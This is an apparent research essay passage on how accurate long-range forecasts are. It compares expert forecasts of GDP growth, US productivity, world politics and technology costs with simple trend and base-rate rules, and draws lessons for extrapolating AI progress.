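The growth forecasts may overreact because forecasters expect too much of a country's recent growth to continue. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, measured how much growth has persisted in the past by comparing growth in GDP per head in one decade with growth in the next, for up to 142 countries. The correlation was between 0.24 and 0.36 for every pair of neighbouring decades since 1950. With two decades in between, it was 0.15 in one comparison and about zero in the other.

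The result is a coefficient on past growth. A coefficient of 1 means that a country's growth rate continues unchanged, and 0 means that its past growth doesn't help predict its future growth. Estimates from one decade to the next range from 0.21 to 0.38, so a forecaster should expect a country to keep about 30% of its lead over the world average growth rate. That average was about 2% a year, with a standard deviation across countries of 2 percentage points.

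If China and India kept their growth rates from the 2000s, their combined GDP in 2033 would be about $42 trillion higher than if they slowed in the usual way. China's GDP per head grew 9.7% a year in the 2000s. The regression, which also allows for poorer countries catching up, predicted 5.0% a year for 2013 to 2023 and 3.3% for the decade after. India's had grown 6.0% a year, and the regression predicted 4.2% and 3.9% for the same two periods.

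Experts also forecast a slowdown, though a smaller one. In October 2013 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected growth per head of 6.5% in China and 5.1% in India for 2014 to 2018. Across 185 countries, each extra percentage point of growth in the previous decade was associated with an extra 0.48 points in the IMF's forecasts, compared with only 0.26 points in actual growth over a comparable earlier period. The difference is about one and a half times its standard error, so it is suggestive at best.

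Whether an outside-view model improves on expert forecasts depends on which model is used. If a country grew at 6% when the world average was 2%, the historical coefficient of 0.26 suggests growth of about 3.0% in the next period. A forecaster who used the IMF's coefficient and the same average would predict 3.9%. Someone who carried the old rate forward, which is a no-change forecast of growth and a trend extrapolation of GDP, would predict 6%. If the historical coefficient is right, the expert forecast is too high by 0.9 points and the extrapolation by 3. Overruling experts with a rule that pulls growth towards the world average could therefore improve the forecast, but overruling them with a continued trend would usually make it worse.

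Ho and Mauro (2015), in *Prognosis*, found something similar in ten-year forecasts that IMF and World Bank teams made for 70 developing economies. For a country with average past growth of 2.4%, the teams typically predicted 3.1%, while a rule based on past reversion to the mean predicted 2.0%. This comparison doesn't show which forecast was more accurate. But Ho and Mauro also compared the IMF's forecasts from 1990 to 2007 for 188 countries with what happened. Forecasters were too optimistic at nearly every horizon up to five years, and their optimism grew with the horizon.

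Trend extrapolation has had some striking successes. Denmark's income per head grew by 1.9% a year from 1890 to 1916. Pritchett and Summers extended that rate for 94 years and came within about 1% of actual income per head in 2010. The extrapolation worked because Denmark was growing at close to the world average, so extending its trend gave nearly the same forecast as assuming a return to the average.

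Growth is pulled towards the average more strongly from below than from above. When Pritchett and Summers estimated the two directions separately, countries with above-average growth kept 0.44 of their lead on average, while countries with below-average growth kept only 0.07 of their shortfall. A single coefficient would therefore underpredict growth in both groups. Even with 0.44, they would expect China to grow at only about 5%.

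For AI, the equivalent question is how much of the recent rate of improvement to carry forward. METR's estimate of the doubling time for task length is less than half as long using data since 2024 as it is using data since 2019. A forecaster who thinks growth rates tend to return to normal would choose a doubling time between the two. But Pritchett and Summers could estimate how strongly growth rates return to normal from 142 countries over six decades, and nobody has a comparable collection of AI trends.

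### Simple models at 10, 25 and 50 years

Some simple models give realistic ranges decades ahead, even if experts misjudge their own accuracy at two years. Lunsford and West (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six simple models on ten economic quantities and found that some gave realistic ranges at both 10 and 25 years. The 2024 version of the paper also covers 50 years, where none of the six gave realistic ranges.

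The data consist of 136 series from up to 18 countries, most running from the 1870s to 2020. Starting with 48 years of data, each model forecast the average value over the next 10, 25 and 50 years and gave a range that should contain the outcome 68% of the time. The researchers then moved forward a year and repeated the exercise. A model is well calibrated if about 68% of outcomes fall inside its ranges.

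Lunsford and West divided the series into those that tend to return to an average (growth rates, inflation and stock returns) and those that can drift for decades (interest rates, real exchange rates and the share of investment in GDP). For each of the three simplest models, the table shows the share of outcomes inside the range for the median series in each group.

| Model | Returning series, 10 years | 25 | 50 | Drifting series, 10 years | 25 | 50 |
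|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 50% | 42% | 27% | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| Autoregression | 70% | 66% | 54% | 55% | 40% | 31% |
| Latest value | 95% | 98% | 100% | 70% | 72% | 78% |

For series that return to an average, the autoregression did well at 10 and 25 years, as did a more flexible model that estimates how persistent the series is and allows for several possible answers. For drifting series, the latest value worked best. Using the wrong model for the group produced very poor ranges. For drifting series, ranges built around the historical average missed seven out of eight outcomes at ten years. For returning series, ranges built around the latest value were so wide that they contained almost every outcome.

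The medians look better than the results for many individual series. At 25 years, the latest-value model's coverage on drifting series ran from 39% to 84% across the middle half of cases, and Lunsford and West called the model tolerable partly because of a further check of its whole probability distribution. At 50 years, the autoregression's coverage on returning series ran from 28% to 80%. There is also little independent evidence at these horizons. After its first 48 years, a typical series provides about ten separate 10-year periods, four 25-year periods and two 50-year periods.

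A well-calibrated forecast can still be imprecise. On drifting series, the latest-value ranges were typically about three times as wide as the historical-average ranges at 10 years and more than six times as wide at 25. Lunsford and West therefore also used a score that penalises wide ranges and misses. The latest value still had a lower penalty than the historical average on drifting series, by 48% at 10 years and 17% at 25. On returning series, the autoregression and the historical average were practically tied.

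They didn't score any experts, so their results can't show whether experts or models make better central forecasts at 25 years. The results do support taking the width of the range from past data, even when an expert provides the central forecast. This requires a long record and a good idea of whether the series drifts. The models began with 48 years of data, whereas METR's task-length trend covers about seven.

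## US productivity through the internet boom

In the 1990s, as computers and the internet spread through American business, economists published ten-year forecasts of labour productivity, or output per hour of work. This is the closest parallel to AI in economics, because the forecasters could see a powerful new technology arriving and had to judge how much it would add to growth.

The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) has collected ten-year productivity forecasts since 1992. Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* compares them with actual growth. The median forecast stayed at 1.5% a year from 1992 to 1998, but growth over the following decade was between 2.1% and 2.7%, depending on the starting year. By 2004 the panel had raised its forecast to 2.5%, and growth then fell to 1.3%. The forecast was back down to 1.3% in February 2023, in the first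 survey after ChatGPT's release, and was 1.8% in early 2026.

So the panel was too pessimistic before the boom and too optimistic at its end. Whether a simple rule would have done better depends on what someone using it could have known at the time.

### What simple rules would have predicted

In February 1997 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity had grown by an average of 0.7% a year over the previous ten years (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007, *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*). Extrapolating that average would have given a much worse forecast than the panel's 1.5%.

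A longer average, over the half-century to 1996, gives a different answer of about 2.0% a year. It combines productivity growth of 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 with about 1.1% a year over the next 23 years, weighted by the length of each period. The economist Alan Blinder used the 1.1% figure in 1997 as an estimate of the trend (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004, *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*).

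For 2004, the yearly figures that Edge and colleagues collected give a ten-year average of 2.5%. Extending the longer average to 2003, with the revised figures for 1990 onwards, gives about 2.2%. The table compares these rules with the panel and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic projections for Congress. Figures are percentages a year, and misses are in percentage points.

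| Forecast | Early 1997 | Miss | Early 2004 | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPF median | 1.5 | 0.6–1.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| CBO | 1.2 | 0.9–1.5 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Average of the last ten years | 0.7 | 1.4–2.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Average since 1947 | 2.0 | 0.1–0.7 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Growth over the following decade | 2.1–2.7 | | 1.3 | |

The panel beat the ten-year average in 1997 and tied with it in 2004. A difference in definitions may explain a little of the panel's 1997 lead, but not enough to change the ranking. The survey question was about "productivity" in general, while the other figures exclude farms, and including farms had added about 0.2 points to growth.

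The average since 1947 was closer than the panel both times. But someone using it in 1997 would have had to set aside 23 years of slow growth. The same rule had also failed badly in 1973, when it gave a forecast of 2.8% and growth then averaged 1.1% on the figures available in 1997. Experts were slow to notice that change too. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers forecast 2.8% in 1970, still expected 2.4% in 1974, and didn't come down to 1.5% until 1979. The long average did well in 1997 and 2004 because growth rose and then fell back, but it does badly when growth settles at a new level. Nobody in 1997 could be sure which would happen.

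### How revisions hid the acceleration

The 0.7% average was low partly because the data were wrong. The bureau's first estimate of productivity growth in 1996 was 0.8%. The estimate rose to 1.9% a year later, after a survey showed that people worked fewer hours than the bureau had assumed. By 2007 it was 2.7%. Government statisticians also began to count software as an investment in 1999.

Edge and colleagues list the productivity growth figures available each January, which show how much inaccurate data would have distorted an extrapolation. Growth from 1990 to 1996 averaged 0.9% a year in the figures available in January 1997 and 1.6% in those available in 2004. Accurate data would thus have closed roughly half the gap between the recent average and the growth that followed, and the other half came from a real acceleration that had yet to happen.

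Revisions most distort the forecasts of rules that rely on recent years. Raising the 1996 figure from 0.8% to 2.7% adds 0.19 percentage points to a ten-year average, but only 0.04 to a fifty-year average. A rule that reacts strongly to the latest data may be reacting mostly to measurement error. Anyone who tests such a rule on today's revised data will overrate it.

It is less clear how long this problem lasts. Glaser, Meyer and colleagues studied official productivity figures for 2000 to 2015 and found large revisions in the first months and negligible ones after five years. *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) uses a much longer record and finds that revisions made more than five years after the first release are at least about 60% as large as the ordinary year-to-year variation in growth. The longer record includes more of the occasional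 overhauls in which statisticians change definitions and rewrite decades of data, which may explain the difference.

Even perfect data would leave a forecaster unsure of the trend. Goto and colleagues find that later growth figures change economists' view of a past trend more than corrections to the old figures do. One of their examples is growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Official estimates of this growth for 2010 stayed near 3%. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) first put the underlying rate for that year at 1.2%, lowered it to 0.6%, and then raised it to 3.0% in 2021. The CBO took a decade to change its mind about how much of the growth was a temporary rebound from recession.

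### Why the errors ran in one direction for years

Edge and colleagues show that a very simple rule reproduces how the experts changed their minds. Each year, the rule moves its estimate of the trend 11.5% of the way towards the latest growth figure:

$$\text{new trend} = \text{old trend} + 0.115 \times (\text{latest growth} - \text{old trend})$$

Edge and colleagues took the 11.5% from an earlier study of GDP growth rather than fitting it to the forecasts. With only the data available each January, the rule closely followed the SPF's average forecast from 1995 to 2004, including the dips in 1997 and 2002. It also tracked forecasts from the CBO and the Council of Economic Advisers. When they used revised data instead, the rule no longer matched the forecasts.

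Although the panelists knew about the internet, their forecasts changed direction at the same time as those of the rule, which used only past productivity growth. Their knowledge of the technology seems to have had little influence on when they revised their forecasts.

The rule also shows how a sensible forecaster can err in the same direction for years. After a permanent rise in growth, its forecast will reflect 46% of the rise after five years and 71% after ten, and will tend to be too low in the meantime. Reacting faster would not have solved the problem. A version that moved 22% of the way each year forecast 0.8% in 1997 and 3.2% in 2004, both further from the outcome, while a version that moved 8% forecast 1.2% and 2.4%, both slightly closer. The standard deviation of annual productivity growth is about as large as the shifts of the 1970s and 1990s, so even a forecaster who knew the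 old average and the exact date of the change would need about four years of data before the shift was twice its standard error.

The CBO more than doubled its ten-year productivity forecast between 1997 and 2001, from 1.15% to 2.7%. Partly as a result, its budget projection for 2007 went from a deficit of $278 billion to a surplus of $573 billion. It was still optimistic after the boom. In 2005 it estimated that potential output outside farming and government would grow by 3.43% a year from 2000 to 2015, according to the think tank CEPR. Ten years later its estimate was 2.45%, with almost half of the reduction coming from fewer hours worked and the rest from slower productivity growth. Jorgenson and colleagues, who had spent years measuring what computers contributed to growth, were also too optimistic. In 2007 they predicted that productivity would grow by about 2.5% a year over the next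 decade, and saw little evidence of a return to the slow growth of the 1970s and 1980s.

*Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) examines the CBO's forecasts of total output growth from 1976 to 2019. The forecasts were too low for several years in the late 1990s and too high for several years after the 2008–09 recession. One year ahead, a forecast 1 percentage point higher was associated with growth 0.94 points higher. Three years ahead, the figure was 0.03, so the forecasts were no help in predicting whether growth would be fast or slow. Four and five years ahead, it was about −0.4, so high forecasts tended to precede low growth, though the five-year figure is not clearly different from zero. The long-range forecasts also overreacted to news, as in the 89-country survey.

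Farmer and colleagues argue that even careful forecasters can make these errors when they have to learn how the economy works from limited data. In their model, some shocks change output permanently and others fade. The two kinds look much alike from quarter to quarter, so forecasters need long experience to learn how common each is. They gave simulated forecasters broad initial beliefs in 1959 and let them update correctly on the data published each year. After decades of learning, most of the simulated forecasters' beliefs about how output behaves had hardly changed. Their forecasts, like the CBO's, were too low in the late 1990s and too high in the early 2010s.

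The match is partly a result of the method, since Farmer and colleagues searched for the initial beliefs that best reproduced the CBO's pattern of errors. It is also imperfect, because the simulated forecasts two years ahead were too high by 1.65 points on average, compared with 0.27 for the CBO. The evidence that learning is slow is harder to dismiss. In a related simulation of interest rates, where they knew the true process, the simulated forecasters were still far from learning it after 70 years.

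If forecasters err this way because the long run is hard to learn about, a series of past errors is a poor guide to correcting the next forecast. Someone who noticed in 2004 that the panel's forecasts had been too low throughout the 1990s, and added a percentage point to its new one, would have predicted 3.5%, but the outcome was 1.3%.

### Forecasts of growth under AI

Economists again expect a new technology to change growth only modestly. For the Forecasting Research Institute working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants gave an overall forecast of US GDP growth and separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most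 cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives the median overall and rapid-scenario forecasts in percent a year.

| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29 if AI progress is rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

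The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, and a moderate scenario 47%. Their overall forecast of 2.5% is barely above the 2.4% average of the previous five years, but it exceeds most official and private projections, which range from 1.9% to 2.1% for 2025 to 2029. CBO (2026) expects potential output to grow by 2.1% a year until 2030 and 1.8% from 2031 to 2036. The economists expected total factor productivity growth to rise from about 1.0% to 1.2% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050. Those gains of about 0.2 and 0.5 points are smaller than the 0.65 points that information technology contributed in the late 1990s, by one estimate.

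The economists Karger and colleagues questioned based their judgment largely on a reference class of earlier technologies. They most often said that new technologies take a long time to spread, and cited electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

The 1990s give some reason to discount the caution of these forecasts. The SPF panel did not raise its productivity forecast until the official data had improved, several years into the boom, so a small change in its forecast during the first years of AI adoption is weak evidence that the eventual effect will be small. The rise in the forecast from 1.3% to 1.8% since 2023 also doesn't establish that an AI boom has begun, because the panel's largest increase came shortly before growth slowed. If the present forecast is wrong by as much as the 2004 forecast was,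 productivity growth over the next decade could be as low as 0.6% or as high as 3.0%. That range rests on very few cases, since the panel has been making ten-year productivity forecasts for just over three decades.

Karger and colleagues find that economists' disagreements about long-run growth come mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how quickly AI will improve. Economists had a similar difficulty with computers, which everyone could see were improving. Studies in the mid-1990s found that computers made up too small a share of the country's capital to add much to growth, which was correct until businesses began buying far more of them. A reliable extrapolation of AI capabilities would therefore settle only part of the disagreement about growth.

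The 1990s are much weaker evidence about the rapid scenario. The economists' range for growth in 2045 to 2049 under that scenario is 1% to 7%, and some theorists think growth could be far higher if AI automated research as well as production, because each advance would then speed up the next. Computers in the 1990s assisted researchers but did not replace them. Whether the internet boom belongs in the same reference class as AI depends on whether AI will replace them, which we can't determine from 1990s productivity statistics.

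## World politics from five to twenty-five years ahead

People who forecast wars, elections and border changes often have much less data than economic forecasters, who work with quantities that statisticians have measured for decades. Few researchers had checked the accuracy of political forecasts before the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about twenty years collecting and scoring experts' predictions and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A smaller set of forecasts from the same project reached 25 years ahead, and Tetlock and three co-authors scored those after the period ended in 2022.

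### The 2005 study

The book's first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, describes the participants as professionals from academia, government and think tanks. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that about 280 people made some 28,000 predictions. Other accounts give 82,361, probably because most questions had three answers and the experts gave a probability for each. One such question, from *21 Expert Political judgment* on Jason Collins's website, is whether a country's GDP growth will be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher.

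Each expert answered questions about two countries within their specialty and two outside it, so most of the "non-experts" in the results were specialists in something else.

The average expert did slightly better than a forecaster who gave every answer equal odds, and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Experts also had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader or policy and on economic indicators. Statistical models did best. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* identifies them as autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities. Such models need a regular series of past data, which exists for inflation or public spending but not for most coups or border changes.

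The averages hide a large difference between two groups of experts. Those who applied one big idea to everything did worse than if they had given every outcome equal odds, while those who drew on many sources and doubted their own conclusions beat equal odds and sometimes the extrapolation rule too, though not by much.

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser's review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the book's scores by forecast horizon. The table converts them into more familiar units using Tetlock's own guide. Most forecasts in the longer-horizon group are for three to five years ahead.

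| Forecasts | Typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1–2 years | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, mostly 3–5 years | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, 1–2 years | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, mostly 3–5 years | 14 points | 13% |

The experts forecast slightly better than the non-experts one to two years ahead, but no better three to five years ahead. These figures compare two groups of people, so they don't show whether the experts fell further behind the extrapolation rule as the horizon lengthened.

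The experts' accuracy fell at longer range, but only from 16% to 13%, where pure chance would be 0%. Tetlock later wrote that it "declined toward chance five years out", and people often cite this as evidence that long-range forecasting is hopeless. But the book had almost no data beyond five years, because only a few ten-year forecasts had come due.

Popular accounts also exaggerate when they say that the experts did no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2007), objects that the choice of questions favored the chimpanzee. Tetlock deliberately left out questions with obvious answers, on which experts would have scored well, and the researchers had already narrowed the possible futures to three sensible options, which helped the chimpanzee. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*,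 Tetlock called it a "somewhat dangerous misreading" to use the book as a reason to ignore experts on the consequences of Brexit.

### Nuclear weapons and borders

In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock also asked small groups for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how those forecasts turned out. The forecasts covered two subjects in which change is slow and uncommon, chosen to give long-range forecasters a fair chance.

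The first subject was whether a country would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test. Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Fifteen of the 47 counted as specialists because they said they had worked on nuclear weapons. The questions covered 21 countries each time, mostly ones with a past or present weapons programme or the means to start one. Only the 1997 group considered the second subject, whether a country's borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. It had 40 questions, and nine of the people who answered were specialists.

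The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate forecast gives every case the same probability, equal to how often the event happened over that period. The skill rows are approximate because the published scores have only two decimal places.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** how often it happened | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
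| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| No change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Specialists' skill against the base rate | unclear | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| **Borders:** how often it happened | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| No change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Specialists' skill against the base rate | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

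On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was about half that of the base-rate forecast even at 25 years. At five years they had no clear lead over it, because almost nothing had happened, so a forecast of no change was nearly perfect. On borders, specialists and generalists were equally accurate, and most of their lead over the base rate had disappeared by 25 years.

The base-rate forecast that the specialists beat had the benefit of hindsight, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how often these events would happen. But it was a very crude outside-view model, which gave Pakistan the same chance of building a bomb as Sweden. A fairer rule would use a narrower reference class, such as countries with an active weapons programme and a serious enemy. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the answers to a handful of questions about such conditions might reproduce the specialists' forecasts,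 but they didn't test a rule of this kind, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have beaten a good one.

The specialists were better than the generalists at distinguishing countries that would go nuclear from those that wouldn't. In 25-year forecasts, the specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the cases where a country went nuclear and 9% to the others, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists put the chance above 50% at any horizon, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists.

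*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, adds a measure of how well each group ranked the cases: the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On nuclear questions, the specialists slipped from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25, while the generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89, so the specialists' lead grew with the horizon. On borders, both groups fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

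Some of the error at long range came from poor arithmetic. Someone who sees a 20% chance of an event in the next five years, and expects the risk to stay constant, should give it 36% over ten years and 67% over 25:

$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.2)^{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of five-year periods. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their later forecasts by less than this formula implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to it. The formula wouldn't apply if the forecasters expected the risk to fall over time, but it is a useful check because it doesn't require waiting for the outcome.

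Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy most when they looked 25 years ahead. At that range, a plain average did slightly better than a more complex method designed to combine forecasters' private information. Much of the disagreement about distant years was therefore probably noise. Noise is also one explanation for the overreaction in long-range growth forecasts.

### How much depends on what happened

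Only India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea, in 2006, went nuclear during the period. These three countries make up five of the 42 cases at the 25-year horizon because forecasters considered Pakistan and North Korea in both 1988 and 1997. The significance tests treat 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as if they were independent, which exaggerates the amount of evidence.

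Tetlock and his coauthors therefore asked how the scores would have changed if history had gone differently. Iran was the only near miss that they and their colleagues found at least moderately plausible. If Iran had become a nuclear power between 2008 and 2022, the specialists' lead would have grown slightly, because they had given this a 52% chance of happening within 25 years, while the generalists had given it 46%. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed, everyone's errors would have been much larger and the gap between the groups would have narrowed from about 0.03 to 0.02. For the border forecasts, assuming that Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had seceded made little difference to the comparison between specialists and generalists.

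The 1997 group also forecast whether a nuclear weapon would be used in combat, and the results on this third question were much more fragile. The nuclear specialists put the chance at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, and the other forecasters put it at 13% and 18%. The table shows each group's average Brier score over both horizons, first for what happened and then for two imagined alternatives.

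| Outcome | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapon used (actual) | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| First used between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| First used between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

A single event would have reversed the ranking. We can't tell whether the specialists judged the risk correctly or were lucky, because a forecaster who gives a rare catastrophe a very low probability will score well in any period without one.

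### Why knowledge lasted in one subject

A country that wants a nuclear bomb has to obtain enriched uranium or plutonium, build a weapon and test it. These steps take years, and the physics behind them doesn't change. In 1997, one forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006.

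Borders can change in many more ways. A secession may depend on a referendum, a civil war, a foreign army or the collapse of a government, and knowing what mattered in Sudan may not help much with Canada. In their reply to commentators, Tetlock and his co-authors adopt the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them.

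In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast emphasises technical knowledge. An attentive newspaper reader can follow a border dispute fairly well, but is likely to misread reports about a nuclear programme and underestimate how hard it is to build a weapon. This fits the generalists' higher rate of false alarms.

Etel Solingen, another commentator, suggests that the generalists relied too much on a theory that states arm themselves whenever they have dangerous neighbours and the means to do so. If so, they should have overestimated the risk mainly for countries such as Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. The published averages offer little support for this. The generalists' 25-year forecasts exceeded the specialists' by about 4 points on average, both for the eight countries that fit the theory and for the 12 other places that stayed non-nuclear. The generalists seem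 to have been worse at ruling out countries of both kinds.

Another possible explanation for the result on borders is that few of the "specialists" probably knew much about more than a handful of the disputes on the list. They had written about secession, civil war or boundary disputes in general. Experts on each dispute might have done better.

This comparison covers only two subjects, so it can only suggest where expert knowledge lasts. The explanations also came after the results, and a convincing test would require predicting which subjects favour experts before the results are known.

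### Why long-range accuracy is hard to measure

Open Philanthropy studied a larger collection of old forecasts and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, with no description of what such a machine would be able to do. Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, and there is usually no forecast of the same thing from a simple rule to compare with theirs.

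Even precise forecasts can be hard to score fairly. A forecast from 1978 said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, about 3 points higher. But one study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, and marked this one wrong because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

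Forecasting websites avoid many of these problems by recording probabilities, but their long-range questions differ from their short-range ones. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a site where anyone can post and judge questions. The average Brier score was 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead, so the longer-range forecasts seemed more accurate.

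The likely reason is that the long-range questions were easier. Suppose forecasters score 0.20 at short range and 0.24 at long range on elections, and 0.03 and 0.05 on rare disasters. They do worse at long range on both, but if elections make up 80% of the short-range questions and 20% of the long-range ones, the average score improves from 0.17 to 0.09. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Asking the same question at several horizons, as Tetlock did, helps but doesn't remove the problem, because an event is more likely to happen within 25 years than within five. So the scores still have to be compared with a benchmark at each horizon.

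On Metaculus, a forecasting site with stricter rules for settling questions, accuracy fell slightly as forecasts looked further ahead. The crowd's Brier score was 0.151 for horizons under a year and 0.167 and 0.169 for the two groups with longer horizons, but the analysis covered only 798 questions, few of them long-range. Long-range forecasts are also scarce on PredictionBook, where 3% looked more than five years ahead. The Good Judgment Project, the tournament in which Tetlock's team identified superforecasters, mostly asked about events one to six months away, so it provides little evidence of how accurately they can forecast AI decades ahead.

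The long-range questions that forecasting sites have already settled may also be unrepresentative. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can close as soon as it happens, but otherwise stays open until 2040. Early results will therefore include too many events that happened quickly.

Even so, forecasters on both sites expected too many events to happen, and the bias grew with the horizon. Rethink Priorities used half of the data from PredictionBook's more active users to estimate a correction, which lowered a 50% forecast to about 45% for horizons under a year and 32% for horizons over five years. The corrected forecasts still weren't well calibrated beyond a year, so the exact figures aren't very reliable. Many questions were about whether a particular event would happen, and forecasters may have given too little weight to how rarely such events occur. If so, base rates would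 have improved their long-range forecasts more than their short-range ones.

Large samples can also contain less evidence than they seem to, because one surprise can spoil many forecasts at once. The pandemic probably affected a large share of the predictions made in 2015 about 2020, on subjects from travel to public debt. The nuclear forecasts have the same weakness on a smaller scale. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998 after India did, and a forecaster who foresaw India's decision needed little more insight to foresee Pakistan's.

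## Expert estimates and learning curves for technology costs

The costs of many technologies fall by a fairly steady percentage each year. Forecasts of what a solar panel or a wind turbine will cost can therefore usually be compared with a good simple rule, unlike most political forecasts, and researchers have scored experts and trend rules against the same outcomes. Technology costs are also a closer match for AI than inflation or GDP growth, because task length and several other measures of AI ability have grown exponentially.

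### Two rules for extending a cost trend

Moore's law began as a prediction by Gordon Moore, later Intel's chief executive, about how quickly the number of transistors on a chip would double. Researchers now use the name for a general rule that a technology's cost changes at a constant rate over time:

$$p_t = p_0 e^{\mu t}$$

Here $p_0$ is the cost today, $t$ is the number of years ahead and $\mu$ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the cost is falling. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) applies the rule to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, after falling by about 10% a year since 1980. The forecast for 2030, 17 years later, is 0.82 × $e^{-1.7}$, or about $0.15 per watt.

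Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for aircraft, relates cost to cumulative production, meaning everything made so far:

$$c = a x^{-w}$$

Here $x$ is cumulative production, $a$ is a constant and $w$ measures how strongly cost responds to experience. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launches, finds that each 1% increase in the total payload sent to space was associated with a 0.34% fall in the cost per kilogram. So $w$ is 0.34, and each doubling of the total payload corresponds to a fall in cost of about 21%.

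Suppose a product with the same $w$ costs $100 and its cumulative production doubles every two years. Wright's law gives $31 after ten years. Moore's law, fitted to the same history, gives a fall of about 11% a year and also reaches $31. If cumulative production then doubles only every four years, the Wright's law forecast rises to $55, while the Moore's law forecast is still $31.

The two rules usually agree because production also tends to grow exponentially. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found exponential production growth in nearly all of the 62 technologies they studied. But Wright's law gives the cost at a certain level of production, so using it to predict a date also requires a production forecast. Extrapolating AI ability over time avoids this step only by assuming that the trend's drivers, such as spending on computing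 power, will keep growing as they have.

### Experts against trend models

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, carried out the most direct test. Their expert forecasts came from elicitations, which are structured surveys that ask specialists for a range of possible costs and how likely each is. The rival forecasts came from four models based on Moore's or Wright's law. Meng and her co-authors compared both with actual costs in 2019, at horizons of up to ten years. The six technologies were nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*

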